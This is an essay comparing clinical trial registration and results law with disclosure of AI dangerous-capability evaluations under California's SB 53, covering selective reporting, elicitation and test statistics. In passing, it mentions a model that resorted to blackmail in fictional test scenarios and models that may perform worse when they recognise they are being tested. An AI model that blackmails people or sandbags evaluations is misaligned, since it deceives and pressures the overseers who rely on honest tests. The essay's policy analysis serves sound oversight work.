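# Where the comparison between clinical trial disclosure and AI dangerous-capability findings breaks down

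## What clinical trial law and frontier AI law require to be published

The United States and the European Union legally require those who test medical treatments on people to list each study in a public register and publish the results afterwards. This duty, called clinical trial disclosure, falls mainly on the sponsor, which is the company, university or agency behind the trial. It applies whether the treatment worked, failed or did harm. A results mandate is a legal duty to publish a study's results whatever they show.

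AI developers also study whether their own systems are dangerous, for instance whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or could break into computer networks on its own. A dangerous-capability finding is a conclusion on such a question, together with the evidence for it. People who want AI companies to publish more of these findings often point to clinical trials as an example to follow. How well the comparison holds depends first on what each body of law requires to be published.

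### Registering a trial

In the United States, a new drug needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before anyone may sell it. Section 801 of the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, which Congress passed in 2007, requires sponsors to file their trials with ClinicalTrials.gov, a public database that the National Library of Medicine runs. Most of the detail is in a 2016 regulation, *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Information Submission* (Part 11 of title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations), whose fullest requirements date from January 18, 2017.

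Every trial has one responsible party, which is the sponsor by default. The sponsor may hand the role to the principal investigator (the scientist in charge) only if that person runs the trial, controls the data, has the right to publish the results and can meet the filing duties.

Part 11 covers drug trials from phase 2 onwards in which researchers assign people to a treatment under a written plan. The trial must have a site in the United States, test a product made there for export, or have an FDA file for testing the drug. Part 11 also covers most comparative trials of medical devices.

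Phase 1 drug trials are exempt. These are small early studies, often the first in humans, in which researchers look mainly for side effects and a tolerable dose. Small feasibility studies of devices are also exempt, as are prototype tests that mainly measure whether the device functions rather than whether patients get better. Observational studies, in which researchers follow patients without assigning them a treatment, are exempt too, except for certain studies of devices in children that the FDA orders. So the duty starts roughly when a sponsor has finished exploring and has something definite to test.

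The responsible party must register the trial within 21 days of enrolling the first participant. The entry includes a plain-language summary with the hypothesis, study design, treatment, planned number of participants and expected completion dates. It also lists the outcomes the trial will measure, with the metric and time point for each. The entry for a trial of a blood-pressure drug might list the change in systolic pressure, in millimetres of mercury, twelve weeks after the first dose.

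Part 11 defines an outcome measure as "a pre-specified measurement that will be used to determine the effect" of whatever the trial is testing. The primary outcome is the one of greatest importance in the protocol, the written description of a study's aims, design and methods. A secondary outcome measure is less important but still part of the analysis plan, and it "is not specified as an exploratory or other measure". Under these definitions, a measurement that the sponsor names in writing before collecting the data is a prespecified outcome. If the plan leaves a measurement out or labels it exploratory, it is an exploratory outcome, and the duty to report outcome data does not cover it.

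The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the library's parent agency, must post a drug trial's registration within 30 days of receiving it. But a device trial's registration stays off the public site until the FDA has approved or cleared the device, unless the sponsor agrees to earlier posting.

Sponsors must update a trial's entry at least once a year, and within 30 days for some changes. If they suspend or terminate a trial, they must give the reason. Earlier versions of the entry remain on the site, so a reader can see if a sponsor replaced one primary outcome with another, and when.

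### Reporting the results

Results are due one year after the primary completion date, the day on which researchers examine the last participant for the primary outcome. Trials that stop early must still report results. For trials that reached primary completion on or after January 18, 2017, the Code of Federal Regulations requires results whether or not the FDA has approved the product, so a company that abandons a drug after a disappointing phase 2 trial must still make the results public.

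The numbers come in a fixed form. The responsible party must file:

- participant flow, meaning how many people started and how many completed the trial in each arm (an arm is a group assigned to the same treatment);
- baseline characteristics of the participants, such as age and sex;
- data for every primary and secondary outcome, arm by arm, with the statistical tests that the plan called for;
- adverse events, in three tables: all serious events, other events that affected more than 5 percent of any arm, and deaths from any cause;
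- the protocol and the statistical analysis plan, with their amendments.

Some of the smaller requirements make selective reporting harder. Each outcome must be labelled as primary, secondary, other prespecified, or post hoc (thought of afterwards). A sponsor can therefore add a finding that turned up during the analysis, but cannot present it as something the trial set out to measure. If the sponsor has already publicised a statistical analysis of the trial's outcomes, the record must include that analysis, whether or not it was planned. An adverse event counts whether or not anyone thinks the treatment caused it, so the sponsor cannot exclude one by judging it unrelated. If the principal investigator does not work for the sponsor, the record must disclose any agreement that restricts the investigator from discussing or publishing the results.

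None of this amounts to a verdict on the drug. Part 11 requires tables and source documents, and readers draw their own conclusions.

Sponsors may black out personal details, trade secrets and confidential commercial information in the protocol and analysis plan. They may not black out anything that Part 11 requires elsewhere, so the permission does not cover the results tables.

The one-year deadline for results has exceptions. Suppose a company enrols its first patient on March 1, 2027 and examines the last one for the primary outcome on June 30, 2029. It must register the trial by March 22, 2027 and submit results by June 30, 2030. If the drug is new and the company plans to keep developing it, the company can delay the results deadline by certifying this before June 30, 2030. Results are then due 30 days after the FDA approves the drug for the use studied, or 30 days after the company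 has withdrawn its application and left it withdrawn for 210 days. A company testing an approved product for a new use can get a similar delay, but in that case an FDA refusal also starts the 30-day period.

Either delay ends two years after the certificate. In the example, that is late June 2032 at the latest, about three years after the last examination, unless NIH grants an extension for good cause. Sponsors may request more than one extension.

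Only a waiver removes the duty altogether. To request one, the sponsor must describe extraordinary circumstances and explain why a waiver would be consistent with protecting public health or would serve national security. If the government grants it, NIH notes in the public record that a requirement has been waived, and the Secretary of Health and Human Services must explain the decision to Congress within 30 days.

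Information in a filing must not be false or misleading "in any particular". A responsible party who breaks this rule or fails to file risks civil penalties and, in some cases, criminal proceedings. Researchers with grants from the Department of Health and Human Services can also lose their remaining grant funding.

Part 11 governs only the reporting of trials. The FDA and ethics boards deal with trial design under other rules. Part 11 sets no minimum number of patients, requires no placebo group, and lets the sponsor choose which outcomes to measure. A trial counts as "controlled" if it has at least one arm and a prespecified outcome measure, because a patient's own condition at the start can serve as the comparison. A sponsor could therefore run a weak trial and still comply fully with Part 11 by reporting all the required results on time.

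### How developers test AI models

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, as opposed to what it usually does. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, so a model that refuses to write an attack program 99 times out of 100 may still be able to write one.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could break into computers without human help. Engineers set up a closed practice network of twenty machines, plant a known security flaw in each, and instruct the model to fetch a file from every one. The model fetches six files. The engineers then rewrite the instructions, give the model the software that professional security testers use, and allow ten tries per machine instead of one. This time the model fetches thirteen files.

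The two runs used the same model but different elicitation, which is the work of getting a model to show its full ability, whether through prompts, tools, further training or more computing time. A score is therefore evidence about both the model and the people testing it. A model that got into thirteen machines can get into those thirteen. Its failure on the other seven is harder to interpret, because the model may be unable to get into them or the testers may not have found the right instructions.

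To act on a score, the developer needs a threshold, a level of capability at which it will do something different. Suppose the developer has decided that a model able to enter fifteen of the twenty machines must get extra safeguards before release. The model enters thirteen, and the developer announces that it lacks the dangerous capability. This is a rule-out claim, a claim that a model lacks a capability or falls below a stated danger threshold. Anyone who wants to check it needs the score, the number of machines tested and the threshold. They also need an account of the elicitation, because another week's work might have got the model into two more machines, enough to reach the threshold.

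Developers publish such claims in a model report, also called a system card or model card, which describes a model's tests and risks. When California's legislators regulated this kind of disclosure, they acknowledged that the major developers had voluntarily made it standard practice to publish their plans for managing severe risks, but found that not all developers reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

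### California's SB 53

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law on September 29, 2025 and took effect on January 1, 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study of how to implement the act, describes its purpose as generating evidence about AI risks to inform later policy. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies gain some power to check their claims.

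The act covers frontier models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting both the original run and later fine-tuning. It places heavier duties on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information that is already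 available in much the same form elsewhere.

A large developer must first publish a frontier AI framework that explains how it manages these risks. The framework must describe how the company sets capability thresholds, how it assesses models against them, what safeguards it applies based on the results, and how it uses outside evaluators. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. California lets the company choose its own thresholds and tests, but a company that fails to follow its framework violates the act.

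Before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. This is the duty that invites comparison with clinical trials. The developer must also say how far third-party evaluators took part and what else it did to follow its framework. It can include all this in an existing model report. Smaller frontier developers must publish only basic facts about a model, such as its release date, intended uses and restrictions on use.

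SB 53 is stricter than Part 11 on timing but looser on almost everything else. A drug company has at least a year after its last primary measurement to report results, while an AI company must publish its summaries by the day of release.

A trial sponsor must publish results because a trial has ended, whereas an AI developer must publish a summary because it is deploying a model. Under the act, "deploy" means making the model available to third parties, unless the access is mainly for development or evaluation. A company that tests a model, finds an alarming capability and keeps the model in-house therefore has no duty under this provision to tell the public.

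California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. SB 53 therefore requires developers to publish results for released models, but only requires them to report privately to the state on models in internal use.

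The act is also looser about what a summary must contain. It does not define "summary" and has no counterpart to Part 11's list of tables. In the case of the twenty practice machines, a developer could write that it had tested the model's hacking ability and found it below the company's threshold. That would arguably satisfy the duty to summarise an assessment and its result, though it omits the score, the number of machines and every detail of the elicitation. The act encourages fuller disclosure but does not require it. The duty also covers only assessments that the company carries out under its own framework, so the company need not report an extra experiment that an engineer ran outside it.

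A developer may redact what it publishes when necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. These grounds are wider than those in Part 11, and they apply to the risk summaries. The developer must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years.

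California's ban on false statements by AI developers is more lenient than the ban for clinical trials. It prohibits "materially" false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. Only the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties, which for a large developer can be up to $1 million per violation.

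Separate rules cover harm that has already happened. Developers must report a critical safety incident, such as loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The office keeps individual reports out of the public record and will publish anonymised totals each year from 2027. A clinical trial's adverse-event tables, by contrast, are published on a public website with the rest of the results.

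New York and Illinois have enacted laws similar to SB 53, but neither is in force as of early December 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed its final amendments on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, signed on July 6, 2026, also begins to apply on January 1, 2027, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that its framework duty and its yearly independent audit requirement, the first in the country, do not apply until January 1, 2028. The European Union has a code of practice for general-purpose AI, and a federal order of June 2026, Executive Order 14409, covers voluntary government review of new models.

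The main duties compare as follows.

| | Clinical trials (42 CFR Part 11) | Frontier AI (SB 53) |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports results | The sponsor, or a principal investigator in its place | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Plan on the public record | An entry for each trial, naming its outcomes, within 21 days of first enrolment | One company framework; no entry for each test |
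| What makes results due | The last measurement of the primary outcome | Release of a new or substantially modified model |
| Deadline | One year, with delays of up to two years from certification and possible extensions | On or before release |
| What the public gets | Participant flow, baseline data, outcomes, adverse events, protocol and analysis plan | Summaries of risk assessments and their results, and the extent of outside involvement |
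| What may stay secret | Personal and commercial details in the protocol and plan; more only by waiver | Anything within the permitted grounds for redaction, with a description and justification |
| Penalties | Civil penalties, possible criminal proceedings, loss of grant money | Up to $1 million per violation |

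## The argument from clinical trials to AI risk summaries

SB 53 requires much less detail from AI developers than Part 11 requires from trial sponsors. Someone who wants AI risk summaries to look more like trial records can argue as follows:

1. The company that sells a product runs most of the safety tests on it and gains if the results look good.
2. Outsiders cannot easily repeat those tests.
3. Companies that are free to choose what they publish tend to choose the results that favour them.
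4. In medicine, compulsory registration and reporting reduced this selective reporting.
5. Tests of AI models resemble clinical trials in the respects that made registration and reporting work.
6. So AI developers should have to register and report their tests in a similar way.

Trial disclosure consists of separate rules, and the word "similar" leaves open which of them should apply to AI. A person could accept this argument for the public register but reject it for the one-year deadline.

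### Selective reporting of drug trials

Unpublished trials are hard to study because outsiders rarely see them. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, avoided this problem by using the FDA's files. A company seeking approval for a drug must tell the FDA in advance which trials it will rely on and how it will analyse them, and must later submit the results of those planned analyses. The researchers took the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and searched for a journal article on each trial. When they found none, they wrote to the company.

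| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Published in line with the FDA's judgement | Published as a success despite the FDA's judgement | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read only the journals would have seen 51 trials, 48 of them (94 percent) apparently successful. The FDA judged 51 percent of the full set successful. In the 11 articles that contradicted the FDA, the drug had failed to beat the placebo convincingly on the primary outcome, and the articles emphasized a different result. Nine of the 11 left out the primary result. The drugs' average benefit over placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals, about a third larger than the 0.31 in the FDA's data.

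This is strong evidence that a trial's result affected whether and how it was published. Trial size does not explain the pattern, since the published and unpublished trials had similar numbers of patients. But Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had withheld the bad results or journals had rejected them. That matters for AI because developers publish their own model reports without needing an editor's approval. If editors caused most of the bias in medicine, the antidepressant trials are a poorer guide to how AI companies will behave. The 11 relabelled articles are harder to blame on editors alone, because the authors had to write them that way.

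The companies had already given the FDA the full results of these trials, but the journal accounts were still inaccurate. This is a reason to doubt that California's confidential summaries of internal model use will correct what developers tell the public.

### Whether registration helped

Premise 4 is harder to establish. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, 2 (8 percent) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication, but none of the earlier ones.

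Registration could have caused this by making researchers name a primary outcome before they saw the results. A heart trial measures many things, such as deaths, strokes and blood pressure, and a researcher who has not committed to one can pick whichever comes out well. In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment had a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. Without registration, those trials might have been presented as successes.

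Kaplan and Irvin tested some rival explanations. The later trials used placebos about as often as the earlier ones, so tougher comparison treatments are unlikely to be the reason. Missing articles are also an unlikely reason, since researchers had published 88 percent of the trials. But ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit, and the institute had become much more involved in designing and running trials. Because none of the earlier trials were registered and all of the later ones were, the study cannot separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin state that their design does not allow causal conclusions.

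The dates raise another doubt. ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, after funding had begun for 18 of the 25 later trials, so many of the researchers must have registered after their trials were under way. Registering could still have limited what they reported, but these trials don't cleanly test the effect of naming outcomes before collecting data. They also don't test a requirement to report results, since 17 of the 25 were published before Congress passed one in 2007.

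A follow-up on antidepressants, *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022), comes closer. It repeated the comparison for four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA judged 15 of the 30 trials positive and 15 negative. Journal articles matched the FDA's judgement for 7 of the 15 negative trials (47 percent), compared with 11 percent for the older drugs. The articles exaggerated the drugs' benefit by 0.05 standard deviations, down from 0.10 for the older drugs.

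The researchers think that new registration and reporting rules played a major role in the improvement, but they concede that lawsuits and bad publicity over antidepressants might have produced much of it anyway. The threat of fines can hardly explain it, because the government had left more than $5 billion in potential penalties uncollected.

Their list of trials gives a public registry number for 8 of the 15 negative trials. Journals reported 6 of those 8 in line with the FDA, but only 1 of the 7 without a number. This is what premise 4 would predict, but 5 of those 7 trials tested the same drug, vilazodone, so the gap may reflect the history of one product.

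Registration does not stop selective reporting by itself. In the University of Oxford project *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared each article with the trial's protocol, or with its registry entry if no protocol was available, and accepted any openly declared change of outcome. Even so, 58 articles (87 percent) needed correcting. The articles correctly reported 76 percent of the planned primary outcomes and 55 percent of the secondary ones, and added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without declaring them.

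The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected every letter they received.

COMPare had no comparison group of unregistered trials, so it cannot show whether registration made switching rarer. It also assessed journal articles, while Part 11 governs entries on ClinicalTrials.gov. For premise 4, COMPare mainly shows that the registry made switches detectable, but only to people willing to spend one to seven hours on each trial, and that journals often declined to act on what these people found.

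These studies give moderate support to the claim that registering outcomes reduces selective reporting. They give weaker support to the results mandate, because none of them isolates its effect. Anyone who borrows the rules for AI should expect an improvement of uncertain size, and should plan for someone to check that the rules are followed.

### Evidence for the same problem in AI

Premise 1 is easy to defend. Developers choose their own thresholds, run most of the tests and sell the model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), which favours better model reports, concedes that developers have an incentive to present their systems favourably and may disclose selectively. Developers that disclose dangerous findings also risk bad publicity. After Anthropic disclosed in May 2025 that one of its models had used blackmail in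 fictional test scenarios, Fortune (2025) complained of "fear-mongering headlines about an evil AI". A competitor that had not run the test, or had not reported the result, would have avoided such headlines.

Developers sometimes volunteer bad news. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra and said publicly that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Premise 3 allows for such cases because it describes a tendency. Drug companies and journals also published a few failed antidepressant trials as failures.

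A drug company hopes its trial will find an effect, while a developer testing for a dangerous capability hopes to find none. Mellor, Corker and Whaley point out in *Preregistration templates as a new addition to the evidence-based toxicology toolbox* that selective reporting can favour negative results when there is an incentive to do so. The closest medical counterpart of a dangerous-capability finding is therefore a side effect. But the antidepressant and heart studies mainly examined claims about benefits, so they are less direct evidence about how companies report harms.

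Premise 2 holds only in part. Repeating a late-stage drug trial would cost an outsider about $20 million, based on the average in *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, an essay by a physician who has worked on clinical trials. Anyone can query a released AI model for very little money. But outsiders cannot test a model before its release unless the developer lets them, and even afterwards they may lack what the developer used, such as a version of the model that wasn't trained to refuse requests, or private test questions.

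For premise 3, there are plenty of documented gaps:

- In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model report. Fortune (2025) noted that the company had pledged at the White House in 2023 to publish reports for its major releases. Google published its safety results weeks later, according to Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI*.
- In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control, and might have violated California's law. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported the allegation.
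- Developers rarely test a model both before and after adding safeguards, according to *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025). A low score with safeguards in place may only mean that the model refused.
- Of 30 leading AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf), only four had formal published safety and evaluation documents of their own, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*.

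Openness has not steadily improved either. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the average company score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which covers much more than safety tests, rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and then fell to 40 in 2025.

Premise 3 asserts that developers withhold results *because* the results are bad, but this evidence shows only that reports are often late, thin or missing. A company racing to release a model might publish its report late whatever the tests found. To settle the question, someone would have to compare published reports with a complete list of the tests that developers ran, as Turner did for antidepressants, but no public body holds such a list for AI.

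There is indirect evidence that selection would be easy. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists choices a researcher can make, including the model version, the wording of the instructions, the settings that control randomness, and which runs to report. A researcher can try combinations until one gives the desired answer. In the example of the twenty practice machines, the developer could accurately report that the model entered six machines in the first run and leave out the run with better tools, in which it entered thirteen.

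The first two premises apply fairly well to AI. The third is plausible but less well documented than it was for antidepressants in 2008. A register of tests would supply the missing evidence, which is a reason to create one.

### Who has drawn the comparison

People who borrow from medicine want different things from it, and some mainly want governments to know which models exist. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called for a national registry of large AI models, citing as precedents the registration of securities brokers, nuclear materials and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) added the FDA's registers, including its register of clinical trials, to the precedents. Under their plan, developers would have to register a model before deployment, describe how they had tested it, report the results and review the entry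 twice a year. Companies that used a frontier model would have to check that it was registered.

The proposed registry was meant to help governments monitor AI, enforce rules, write new ones and build expertise. Catching selective reporting was not among its main aims. It was also meant to be "pragmatically confidential", which would make it more like the FDA's own files than ClinicalTrials.gov. The antidepressant trials show how misleading the public record can be even when a regulator's files are complete.

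The most literal proposal comes from Samuel Hill of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. *Adaptive Trust Infrastructures for AI* calls for an "AI ClinicalTrials.gov", where organisations would have to register new AI products and major updates and assess their psychological, ethical and societal effects before release. Small pilots, simulations and long-running studies could count as evidence. Hill is more concerned with harms like those of social media, such as anxiety and depression, than with weapons or hacking. High-risk systems would also have to meet set thresholds before release, whereas ClinicalTrials.gov only records trials and plays no part in approving drugs for sale.

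Other writers want better science. *Reproducibility* (2025) proposes that AI conferences and journals require researchers to register their predictions before running experiments, so that readers can tell a prediction from an explanation made up afterwards. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for AI tests, cites medicine's reporting guidelines as a precedent. Another standard, *Evaluation Cards* (2026), includes a field for whether a test's designers registered their plans in advance.

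The physician's essay on drug companies and AI laboratories borrows both the statistics and the paperwork of clinical trials. Suppose a developer wants to show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 teams of a certain skill could get dangerous help from a model. It hires *n* such teams to try, and all of them fail. If the true success rate were *p*, the chance of this would be (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5 percent when *n* is about 3/*p*. Testing for a rate of 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 teams. If each team represented an attacker with $1 million to spend, the experiment would cost about $3 billion. According to the essay, developers today typically rely on teams of three to ten experts, whose failure is weak evidence of what thousands of other people might manage.

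*Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* also raises one of the clearest objections to the comparison. Drug trials are designed to find out whether a product harms the people who take it, not whether someone could use it to attack others. The essay advises the AI industry to look elsewhere for guidance on that kind of misuse.

### When a difference matters

That objection applies to premise 5, as do the five differences that critics can raise between trials and AI capability evaluations. All five concern whether a remedy that helped with drugs would also help with AI. None gives a reason to think that developers have no motive to hide bad results, or that registration failed in medicine.

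A difference between clinical trials and AI tests does not defeat the argument if the disclosure rule would still work. Most AI tests have no patients, for example, but the rule on participant flow would still be useful because it exposes data that has dropped out. If 200 people started a trial and the results cover only 150, readers can ask what happened to the other 50. AI testers also discard data, for instance when software crashes halfway through a run. A developer could apply the same rule by stating how many runs it started and how many it counted.

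A difference therefore matters only if it disables the mechanism by which a particular rule works. The five differences threaten different rules:

| Difference | Rule most at risk | How the rule works in medicine | How the difference might disable it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tests are exploratory | Naming outcomes in advance | The sponsor cannot pick a measurement after seeing the data | Testers may not know what to measure until they have explored the model |
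| AI tests are adversarial | Reporting each outcome in a fixed table | Readers can treat the figures as measurements of the product | The score also depends on the testers' skill, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test |
| Results date quickly | Reporting within a year | Results arrive while doctors still prescribe the drug | A new model or a better technique may have overtaken the result |
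| Publication may help misuse | Publishing methods and results in full | Anyone can check the sponsor's claims | Some of the details could help an attacker |
| Most places have no approval gate | Registering every trial | The FDA's files give a second record to check against | No regulator receives a full set of test results |

A difference between clinical trials and AI testing can undermine one disclosure rule without undermining the others. If AI results go out of date within months, a one-year reporting deadline is useless, but a register of tests would still be useful. Some rules are also easy to fix, as SB 53 shows by setting its deadline on release day.

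The test can also show that an objection applies to something other than what its author intended. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, groups clinical trials with car crash tests and toy safety checks as ways of testing a product before the public gets it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that this approach suits products whose main risk is to the consumer, but that an AI model can do harm while it is still inside the company. This is a serious objection to making everything depend on release, so it counts against SB 53, whose public summaries are due at release, but not against the medical results mandate, which is triggered by the end of a trial.

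## Prespecified outcomes and exploratory capability testing

In a confirmatory study, researchers state a hypothesis and a method of analysis before they collect data to test the hypothesis. In exploratory research, they look for unexpected patterns, which may suggest a hypothesis for a later study. Late-stage drug trials are mainly confirmatory, while much AI capability testing is exploratory because testers often find out what a model can do only by trying things. A critic of the comparison can therefore object that AI developers cannot name their outcomes in advance the way trial sponsors must.

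### Why trials name their outcomes first

Suppose a company tests a drug that does nothing, comparing treated patients with a placebo group on 20 outcomes, such as blood pressure, sleep and hospital visits. By convention, a difference is statistically significant at the 5 percent level if a useless drug would produce one at least that large no more than 5 percent of the time. Each outcome therefore has about a 5 percent chance of a false positive. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. If the company can choose what to report, it can publish that result and leave out the rest.

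If the company names one primary outcome in advance, the chance of a false positive on it is back to 5 percent. If it wants to test all 20, it can use a stricter cut-off of 0.25 percent for each, which keeps the overall chance just under 5 percent. Either way, readers need to know how many measurements the company planned, which they can look up in the register.

Outcomes in real trials tend to be correlated, so the chance of at least one false positive across 20 of them would usually be below 64 percent. But even with five independent outcomes, a useless drug has a 23 percent chance of at least one false positive, and the COMPare project found that journal articles added an average of 5.4 undeclared outcomes per trial.

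AI researchers can search through results much faster than drug companies can. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* includes 2,430 versions of a simulated experiment on anchoring, the tendency to pull an estimate towards a number one has just seen. The versions used different models, instructions and questions. Some showed strong human-like anchoring, some showed none, and some showed the reverse. A researcher who reported only a handful could have defended any of these conclusions.

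That is a serious problem for a study of how models typically behave, but a dangerous-capability test is meant to find out whether any method within an attacker's reach will get the model to do the dangerous thing. If 3 out of 2,430 versions of a hacking test get a model into a bank's network, then the model can get into the network, even though the other 2,427 versions failed.

### When failure is the reassuring result

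A developer making a rule-out claim hopes its testers will find nothing. Suppose a model succeeds at some attack in 0.5 percent of attempts, and testers try it 100 times. The chance that they see no success is 0.995^100, or 61 percent, so they will probably report, truthfully, that the model failed every time. If a user tries the same attack 500 times after release, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.995^500, or 92 percent.

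Stopping early makes this error much more likely. The chance of seeing no success is under 1 percent if the testers make all 1,000 planned attempts, but 61 percent if they stop when the first 100 all fail.

What do 100 failures rule out, then? As with the teams of would-be attackers in the physician's essay, if the true success rate is *p*, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set this chance to 5 percent and solve:

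(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, which gives

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The rule of three puts the 95 percent upper bound on the success rate at about 3/*n* after *n* failures and no successes. For 100 failures the bound is 3 percent, six times the true rate in the example. If the rate were just under that bound, a user who made 500 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once.

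The number of attempts testers need depends on how many times a user will try. Suppose a developer wants to be 95 percent confident that someone who tries 500 times has less than a 5 percent chance of success. The success rate per attempt must then be below about 1 in 9,700, and testers need about 29,000 failures in a row to show that it is. With these thresholds, they need about 58 attempts for each one the user will make.

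For hacking tests, that may be affordable. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests AI models, spent an average of about $10 per run on hacking tasks with a generous computing budget (*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, March 2026). At that price, the user's 500 attempts would cost $5,000 and the testers' 29,000 would cost $290,000. A large developer could afford this for one task, though perhaps not for several hundred.

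The 92 percent figure assumes that users know when they have succeeded. Someone breaking into a computer usually does, but someone who asks 500 times how to make a toxin may get one correct answer and be unable to tell which it is. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect in models allowed to submit repeated answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Further submissions raised the success rate by 25.2 percentage points when the models learned whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when they did not. Repeated attempts are therefore most worrying where success is easy to recognise and failure has few consequences.

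The rule of three also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but that chance depends on the prompt, the tools and the computing time as well as the model. More attempts with the same set-up do not solve this problem. For example, the model entered some practice machines only after the engineers gave it better tools and more tries. A thousand failures on one of those machines with the basic set-up would give an upper bound of 0.3 percent on the chance of success per attempt. That bound would be correct for the basic set-up but would not apply to an attacker with the better tools.

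### Why testers should search widely

Testers looking for dangerous capabilities should try many prompts, tools and budgets and keep whatever works best, much as a determined attacker would. In a drug trial, the same approach would amount to searching for a favorable result.

The best prompt's score can still be misleading. Suppose testers write 20 prompts, each with a true success rate of 30 percent, and try each on ten tasks. There is a 62 percent chance that at least one prompt will score 60 percent or more by luck. If the testers report that prompt's score, they will overstate the model's success rate by a factor of two or more.

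The remedy is to tune prompts and settings on one set of tasks and measure capability on another. Government institutes from ten jurisdictions recommend this in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Testers set aside two to five tasks for open-ended experimentation. They use roughly 70 to 80 percent of the tasks for tuning and keep the other 20 to 30 percent for the reported score, which they should not look at while tuning. The institutes call failing to keep these sets separate one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. They also ask testers to record every change they tried, including the ones they discarded.

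The guidance covers automatically graded tests. It leaves out attempts to break safeguards, human uplift trials and tests in which a model acts over many steps, although it says much of its advice also applies to multi-step tests. Small test sets are a practical difficulty, since twenty practice machines would leave only four to six in the final group.

Some successes are also spurious, because a model may find the answer online or in a file left in the test environment. Testers therefore have to read the logs. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's reach only if the model solved it in at least two independent runs, which screens out flukes. This rule is sensible for tracking progress but too strict for ruling out danger, because a model with a 0.5 percent success rate would almost never meet it in five runs.

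These checks help testers decide whether a success is real and how often to expect it. They are not a reason to search less, because testers who search too little or stop too soon will understate what models can do. The developer's wish to release its product biases results in the same direction, as would a model that does worse when it recognises a test.

### How much better elicitation raises scores

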